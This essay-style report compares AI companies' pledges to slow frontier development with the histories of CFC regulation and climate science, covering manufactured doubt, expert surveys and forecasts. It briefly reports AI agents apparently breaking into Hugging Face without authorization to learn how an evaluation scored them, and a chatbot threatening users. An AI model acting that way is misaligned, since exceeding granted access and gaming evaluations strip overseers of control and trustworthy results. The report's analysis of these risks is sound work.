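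His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where antitrust law prevents this. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

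In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or release of a model. It would also impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

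### What each company has promised

*Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei within hours and wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no promises. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

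Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expects to raise capability significantly. Its older policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models.

| Company | What it has done or promised | What it asks of governments or rivals |
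|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones; a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run; over 100 more staff moved to safety and security; no general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | A wait of 60 to 90 days in law; government power to block training and release; coordination among democracies; talks with China, together with tighter controls on chip exports |
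| OpenAI | Independent evaluators; safety cases before major training runs | Mandatory testing, incident reports, monitoring for misalignment, and alignment tests before release |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific in reply to Amodei | More work on the details |
| xAI | Nothing specific in reply to Amodei | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's list of steps, summarized in Parekh (2026) in *AI*, is the longest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay each step would cause. Lifland found that a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the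 period in which AI takes over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

These figures are medians from a model with very wide margins of error, and nobody can yet check the model against events. They still make the size of the offer easier to judge. Anthropic has adopted roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait that Amodei would like the law to impose, and the rest depends on its rivals.

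The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before people lose the ability to stop the process. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic answered in its June post that a lone pause would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation that is needed. The disagreement depends partly on who would take the lead. Anthropic's absence could make things worse if the new leader were reckless, but would do little harm if it were equally careful. A lone pause might also shock governments into acting, though nobody knows how likely that is.

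None of these promises is legally binding, and the company that makes one usually also decides whether its conditions have been met. Amodei describes the November steps as experiments, and Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had already backed away from a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. OpenAI had promised to pause if a system reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July break-in might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

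### How DuPont changed its position

DuPont made a similar promise in 1975, when it took out full-page newspaper advertisements saying it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. Meanwhile, it argued that the theory was unproven and that controls should wait for more research.

When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a cap on American CFC production in 1980, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight it. The Reagan administration did not pursue the proposal. DuPont then wound down most of its research on substitutes, because they would have cost several times as much as CFCs and no customer would pay the difference unless a rule required it.

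By 1986 CFC sales were growing again, and a lawsuit by an environmental group had forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to set a date for deciding on new controls. In September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, accepted an international limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont soon went further and called for a worldwide limit on emissions. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

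DuPont still didn't think it had to act on its 1975 promise. In February 1988 three senators asked it to stop making CFCs, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-led panel reported that ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely by about the end of the century, although the Montreal Protocol then required only a 50% cut.

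Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its position. Scientific evidence best explains the 1988 decision, since hardly anything else changed in the 20 days between Heckert's refusal and the announcement, and one of DuPont's own scientists had worked with the panel. Science explains 1986 less well than expected regulation does, because scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole that year. American producers had lost most of their spray-can market in 1978 while their European competitors kept theirs, and they did not want another rule that applied only to them.

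James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that profit motivated DuPont's change of position on CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and a ban would create a market for patented substitutes at higher prices, in which DuPont expected to do well. European negotiators had suspected this motive during the talks. But DuPont had no substitute ready for sale in 1986, and its British rival ICI brought the main new refrigerant to market at about the same time as DuPont. Many customers, such as electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, switched to processes that needed no DuPont product at all. Profit probably made the change easier for DuPont to accept but did not prompt it.

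### What a developer could gain from restraint

A company can sometimes benefit from restraining itself even when its competitors don't. Johnson Wax stopped using CFC propellants in 1975, before any federal ban, and advertised the fact. Cheaper propellants were available, so the switch cost the company little.

An AI company can gain in reputation by acting responsibly, even without a treaty. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". By his own account, though, it works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

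Investors did not punish Anthropic for the November steps. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. This may have been a rebound, since the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before. Investors may also have judged that a 14-day wait would hardly affect revenue.

A larger slowdown would be profitable for AI companies only if they all joined. Existing models would then stay competitive for longer, giving companies more time to earn back the cost of training them. CFC quotas similarly raised prices by limiting supply, and American officials expected producers to gain so much that Congress taxed CFCs from 1990 to take back part of the gain. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas a binding limit on AI would threaten most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's value, even if it made the next few years more profitable. DuPont could also sell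 its customers a new refrigerant, while a developer that gives up a more capable model has only its old one to sell.

### Sincerity, self-interest and distraction

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the people who run these companies mean what they say. Amodei, Altman and Musk all raised the risks of AI before they had AI models to advertise. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he was worried about an arms race and hoped that companies could cooperate to prevent it. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk was giving similar warnings in 2014.

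Alexander also points to experts with no commercial interest in AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer such questions, but only a very large difference in response rates could account for all of the concern. Some independent experts also want stricter limits than the companies do. Amodei rejects a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but the Center for AI Safety reports that over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a call for one until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely.

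This evidence is good enough to dismiss the idea that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices, but it doesn't establish that sincere people will act on their fears when doing so is expensive. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and set up xAI the same month.

Dave Karpf, a political scientist who studies the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But he objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a company winning the race wants to design its own supervision and proposes only rules that suit it. He is most persuasive on the evaluators, who are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank supervisors have access by law. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees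 beside them will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, somebody with a stake in Anthropic is probably paying them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. METR's August report on the break-in shows that evaluators can publish findings that embarrass a developer, but OpenAI had chosen to give them access.

Karpf's charge of self-regulation fits the rest of Amodei's programme less well. In September Amodei called for governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, and in November he called for officials to have the power to block training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask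 for the opposite. A waiting period for much more capable models would also slow whichever company was in the lead, and the law would not apply to small firms far from the frontier. Amodei's support for three bills on chip exports does serve Anthropic's interests, because they would hold back Chinese competitors, though he may well believe in them too.

Geoff Mulgan, a former adviser to the British prime minister Tony Blair, takes the harsher view that technology companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) describes this as part of a playbook in which companies also call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe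 but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Talk of catastrophe has not simply replaced legislation either, since the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are largely about catastrophic risk.

The claim about lobbying has more behind it, though it fits some companies much better than others. The two main developers took these positions:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
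|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed |
| Overriding state AI laws (2025) | Opposed the ten-year freeze | Asked the White House for relief from state rules |
| California SB 53 (2025, now law) | Endorsed shortly before it passed | Opposed at first, later pushed to toughen it |
| Federal safety law (2026) | Asked for one that states may exceed | Asked for mandatory national rules |

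In 2023 Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, and told the Senate that he wanted a licensing agency. A year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This sequence is close to what Mulgan describes.

OpenAI has since changed course. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI backed four California bills, covering matters such as independent evaluation and screening for biological threats, and that Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Stanciuc adds that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a large donor to Leading the Future. The bills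 support Alexander's reading in Anthropic's case and, at least until 2025, much of Mulgan's in OpenAI's.

### Whether the warnings bring limits sooner

DuPont's change of position probably shortened the delay on ozone. Once the largest producer accepted an international limit, opponents could no longer tell Congress that the whole American industry considered such a limit unworkable, and the treaty followed within a year. But negotiators were already preparing the treaty, which would also bind DuPont's competitors.

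The warnings about AI have had less opportunity to influence policy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma* (2026) reported in July that developers were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. When they made the case more forcefully in September, Trump was dismissive. The voluntary White House Accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's first essay, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation, so the companies may have influenced it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

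Companies also weaken their call for a slowdown by continuing to compete. When a company warns that AI may be catastrophic while training its next model, a legislator can reasonably wonder how worried the company is. Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI, which gives it a reason to keep going as long as China does, however serious the danger becomes. Opponents of any limit can use the same argument.

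So far the warnings have brought voluntary measures sooner, and perhaps some state laws, but there is little sign that they have brought a binding limit on capability any closer. Six months after governments agreed to make DuPont's competitors halve their CFCs, DuPont promised to give up its own. Anthropic has promised 14 days without any comparable requirement on its competitors.

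## Expert agreement and manufactured doubt

A legislator who distrusts warnings from AI companies can ask scientists with no commercial interest in AI, but the answer will depend on which scientists the legislator asks. By the late 1990s, nearly all independent scientists would have given the same answer about climate change, although an industry campaign made them seem divided.

### How climate scientists came to agree

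The IPCC became more certain with each report that people were warming the planet. In 1990 it wrote that the warming so far could still be largely natural. In 1995 it saw "a discernible human influence on global climate". By 2001 it thought it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely (a chance above 90%) in 2007 and extremely likely (above 95%) in 2013. In 2021 it called the human influence unequivocal.

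In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes measured agreement by reading 928 abstracts on "global climate change" from the previous decade. Three quarters stated or implied that people were causing the warming. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates, and none of the 928 disagreed.

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, extended the count to 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract separately, on a scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection. They disagreed about a third of the time at first. After they had compared reasons, a third person settled the 16% that remained. Two thirds of the abstracts took no position, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% is the share among those that took a position:

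32.6 / (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) ≈ 97%

When the researchers asked scientists to rate their own papers, they got 97.2%, though only about one in seven of the scientists replied.

The economist Richard Tol attacked these figures in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, calling the sample unrepresentative and the data poor. In his later, milder *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he listed checks on the raters that the study lacked and conceded that supplying them would make it the best estimate available. Tol had little doubt that the consensus itself was correct.

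Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry updated the count in 2021. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused climate change. Their consensus figure of over 99% is a share of all the papers sampled, including those that took no position, but it stays above 99% when those are excluded. Counting abstracts is a crude method, since scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts, but no such count has found anything close to an even split.

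All of these counts measure agreement on the cause of the warming, not on how bad it will be or what to do about it. Agreement on the cause did not lead to limits on emissions. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol when the IPCC called human influence on the climate only "discernible". By the time it called that influence "unequivocal", they had replaced binding targets with pledges.

### How companies promoted doubt

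Manufactured doubt is public scepticism about a risk that somebody promotes to prevent regulation, not to improve knowledge. American tobacco companies worked out the method after December 1953, when their executives met in New York to discuss research linking cigarettes to cancer. A 1969 memo from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, put it in four words: "Doubt is our product." In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the same method, and some of the same people, through the disputes over acid rain, ozone and climate. It has four parts:

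1. Fund dissent. The physicist Frederick Seitz, who advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on research grants, also co-founded an institute that went on to dispute climate science.
2. Demand more evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".
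3. Present the question as open. A 1998 plan drafted with the American Petroleum Institute said that victory would come when average citizens recognized the uncertainties in climate science.
4. Postpone the rules. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, he cited the incomplete state of scientific knowledge.

Exxon's own scientists had few such doubts. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected the warming projections in the company's internal documents and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average they implied 0.2 °C of warming per decade, which is about right. The scientists also dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran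 a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The company told the public that its scientists' forecasts were unreliable, even though they were good.

Ozone scientists faced a similar campaign. In 1975 the aerosol industry sent a British professor, Richard Scorer, on a tour of the United States to attack Molina and Rowland's theory. Others blamed volcanoes for the chlorine. As late as September 1995, a congressional committee heard witnesses who disputed the ozone science, a few weeks before Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize for their ozone research.

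Doubt alone therefore cannot explain why climate policy moved more slowly than ozone policy. The difference was how long industry was willing to fund that doubt. DuPont, which had little to lose, stopped disputing the ozone science in 1988, and the remaining doubters had no large industry behind them. Coal and oil companies had reason to keep funding doubt for decades. On this evidence, an incumbent industry funds doubt when it has enough to lose, and the specialist AI developers have as much to lose as any coal company.

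### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The best-documented survey dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues, about 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 replied. Each answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform people at every task, and nearly all then got one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random:

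| Question (shortened) | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome will be extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

In the last row, people asked about extinction from loss of control gave a higher median than people asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Changes of wording moved other answers even further. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance at every occupation was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Answers this sensitive to wording can't support fine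 distinctions, such as whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

The same researchers disagreed about what to do. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But 39% said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 35% said slower progress would. More than half thought people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Many respondents evidently saw a real chance of disaster but thought the public was worried for the wrong reasons.

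Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that most participants were paid, and that 95% of those who started finished. The response rate was 15%, about the same as when Cook and colleagues asked climate scientists to rate their own papers. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or a similar loss of power was also 5%, so committed worriers did not produce the result. But this also means that some of the expert opinion came from people who had barely considered the question.

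Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how extinction would happen. His objection is fair and limits what the survey can prove. The survey does refute the claim that nobody who builds AI is worried, and AI Impacts does not claim much more than that.

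### What forecasters expect

Forecasting panels try to get better estimates by making people give reasons and argue. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups held discussions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's views much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a later project, in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI.

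The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel forecasts two worlds, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work by then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's results from May and June. For a separate study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Nearly all of the experts already worked on the subject.

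| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Sceptics among the 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts among the 22 | The same | 20% |
| Expert panel 2026, slow progress | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
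| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable harm by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The last figure looks the most alarming but describes the mildest event, since a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion and catastrophic AI risk means something far larger. Even so, those experts were more pessimistic than the 2026 panel, which shows how much the answer depends on which experts are asked. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, for harm from any kind of AI failure and with a far lower threshold for deaths.

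The forecasts that can be checked so far do not settle the disagreement. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI did so that July. But according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, people who forecast the near term well were not consistently more or less worried about the long-term danger. The specialists, who were the more worried group, were less wrong about the speed of AI progress, which matters because the 2026 panel's risk estimate for 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid. Forecasters may still be underestimating that speed. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed in April and May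 expected the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

The most famous AI scientists also disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Grey and Segerie list Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster as 10 to 20%, Bengio's as 20%, and LeCun's as less than 0.01%. Bengio's estimate is more than 2,000 times LeCun's, whereas the top of the IPCC's old range for climate sensitivity was three times the bottom.

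### Why this dispute differs from the one over climate

Climate scientists had a physical theory that they could test. In 1859 John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated the resulting warming. From 1958 Charles Keeling recorded the gas building up in the air. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, a pattern that a brighter sun would not produce. Scientists later measured both changes, so a sceptic in 2000 had to find another explanation for all this evidence.

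Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can accept all the measurements and dispute only the conclusions drawn from them. The case for worry starts with the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, and that developers cannot yet verify what goals a system has. Some early behaviour supports the first steps of this argument. For example, OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face, without authorization, to find out how an evaluation scored them. But this doesn't show how often a far more capable system would do the same, or whether people could stop it.

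Engineers have no standard way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Since the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a meltdown by combining the probabilities that pumps, valves and operators will fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this works only if people can list the ways a system may fail, which they can't do for an AI system that performs almost any task in almost any setting. Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk still consists of scenarios without probabilities. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling these risks, but experts have not agreed on what those methods are.

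The ozone warning falls between the warnings about climate and AI. In 1974, Molina and Rowland were predicting ozone loss from CFCs that nobody had yet observed, but chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory. The lack of visible damage was no reason to dismiss them, and it is no reason to dismiss AI researchers. It does mean that honest, informed people can disagree more about AI than they could about the cause of global warming.

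### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies must build products from it and customers must reorganize their work around those products, which took factories about forty years with electric motors. They also argue that a system can do only as much as people allow it to, however intelligent it is, and that people can use audits, monitoring and fail-safes without first working out how to give it the right goals. They would spend on resilience, meaning defences that work whatever the source of an attack. They think restricting AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

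Much of this is persuasive for hospitals and banks, but it is weaker for frontier developers, who are their own first customers and don't have to wait for anyone to reorganize. Anthropic's AI already writes most of the company's new code. In the July break-in, agents also gained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a security failure with ordinary remedies, such as better isolation, and nobody can yet rule that out.

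Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, went further and called it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, the 5% estimate from AI Impacts means little. But then nobody can know that the risk is small either, and Weitzman's argument about extreme outcomes starts from that kind of ignorance.

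Another objection is that calling AI the next climate change assumes the warning about AI is true. Ozone and climate are famous because scientists turned out to be right. Paul Ehrlich's warning in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s was wrong, and so, as far as anyone can tell, were the worst fears about recombinant DNA. It is hard to say how often such warnings fail. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and judged that only four really were false alarms. Most of the 88 concerned chemicals, foods and diseases, about which people had far more experience than they have with advanced AI. The objection is sound. Ozone and climate can suggest how governments would respond to a true warning about AI, but they are no evidence that the warning is true.

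### Telling honest scepticism from the political kind

In 2018, Seth Baum of GCRI distinguished intellectual scepticism about advanced AI, which is meant to improve understanding of the subject, from politicized scepticism, which serves other goals such as avoiding regulation or protecting a field's funding. One person can have both motives. At the time he found only hints of politicized scepticism. Nobody was paying for advertising campaigns, and most sceptics argued courteously in journals.

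Motives are hard to observe, but the tobacco and climate cases suggest what to look for:

| Evidence | Suggests honest scepticism | Suggests politicized scepticism |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Staff say the same in private | Staff are more worried in private, as at Exxon |
| Funding | Open, or unrelated to the rule | Hidden, from companies that the rule would bind |
| Standard of proof | The sceptic names a finding that would be enough, and keeps to it | The standard rises whenever somebody meets it |
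| Rules that would produce evidence | Support, or specific objections to the cost | Opposition to both limits and the means of finding out whether they are necessary |

Narayanan and Kapoor do well on the last test, since they want governments to fund research on AI risks and monitor failures. Other cases are less clear. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues published an article asking governments to meet a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17, including a vice-president at Meta, had business ties that the article did not mention. The article now carries a general note that some authors have other affiliations. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued for waiting until the extra risk from AI is better understood. His firm's founders are major donors to Leading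 the Future. Such interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

Nobody has yet published AI company documents like Exxon's. Whatever their motives, the leading developers publicly voice fears that an oil company would have kept to itself. Most of the tobacco industry's papers came out because American states sued it in the 1990s, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring out internal documents in the same way. So far, AI money has gone mostly into elections and lobbying, and little seems to have gone into disputing the science. Scientists are already so divided over AI risk that a company that wanted doubt would have little need to manufacture it.

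### When asking for evidence becomes a way to wait

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said that AI rules must rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues think such demands can do harm even when sincere, because the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A system can also look safe until it fails, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did through nine successful flights.

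Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how a developer works, for example by requiring it to register systems, assess risks or report incidents, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, and in February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

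Industry usually complains that these measures are a burden and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers already promise to do much of this, and that if disclosure does lead to stricter rules, it will be because the facts persuaded people.

Process rules can also be a way to delay action. Asking for more research was the second part of the tobacco strategy. In 1990 Congress set up a large climate research programme, and for decades it funded excellent science without passing a limit on emissions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist mostly of process rules that replaced proposed bans on releasing dangerous models. By the standard Casper and colleagues propose, this substitution is defensible while the evidence is thin. It becomes a delay if nobody says in advance which findings would justify a ban. A law could name test results or types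 of incident that would automatically bring stricter rules into force, but none of the three state laws does this.

### Panels meant to establish agreement

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Bengio led 96 experts in writing the first edition, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls it the best summary of the evidence, but distinguishes summarizing evidence from forming agreement. IPCC authors meet repeatedly and argue until they can accept a joint statement. Where they can't, they report the disagreement in standard terms, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. No body does this for AI. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take it on, though he concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry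 money.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and report every year. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can work without American support, but most of the frontier developers it needs to understand are American.

Copying the IPCC would also bring its weaknesses. It has produced six full assessments since 1988. At that pace, AI time horizons would double about 17 times between reports if they kept growing at November's rate, so each report would describe systems that no longer mattered. Governments also approve the summary of each report line by line, and any of them can hold out against a sentence. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House whether it could replace the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, who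 had earlier led much of the scientific work on ozone. The next year the United States backed another candidate, and Watson lost. Government approval does have one benefit, since no government can easily disown a text it has accepted.

Another problem for an AI panel is that, like the evaluators at Anthropic, it could study unreleased AI systems only by invitation, unless a law gave it a right of access. Ozone and climate scientists did not have this problem, because anyone with the right instruments can measure stratospheric chlorine or carbon dioxide without a company's permission.

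### Telling the public what experts think

Climate campaigners spent years publicizing the finding that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming, hoping it would build support for action. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this approach on about 1,100 Americans. People who read the 97% figure raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 points more than a control group did. Their belief in human-caused warming and their worry about it rose slightly, and the researchers inferred that support for action rose as a result. Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and found no significant difference in support between the two groups.

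In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues found similar results in a much larger test, which showed such messages to 10,527 people in 27 countries. The messages clearly corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased belief and worry, but had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis made no further difference. Publicizing agreement is worth doing to correct mistaken beliefs about what scientists think, but it seems to be a weak way to win support for a policy.

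AI has no comparable set of experiments. The nearest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the audience put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Because these people chose to attend an event on the subject, their responses can't show how the general public would react.

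A campaign would also struggle to find a figure comparable to the 97% consensus among climate scientists. It could truthfully say that most AI researchers surveyed gave at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, or that 70% want safety research to have more priority. Opponents could reduce people's worry by citing the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, in which 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

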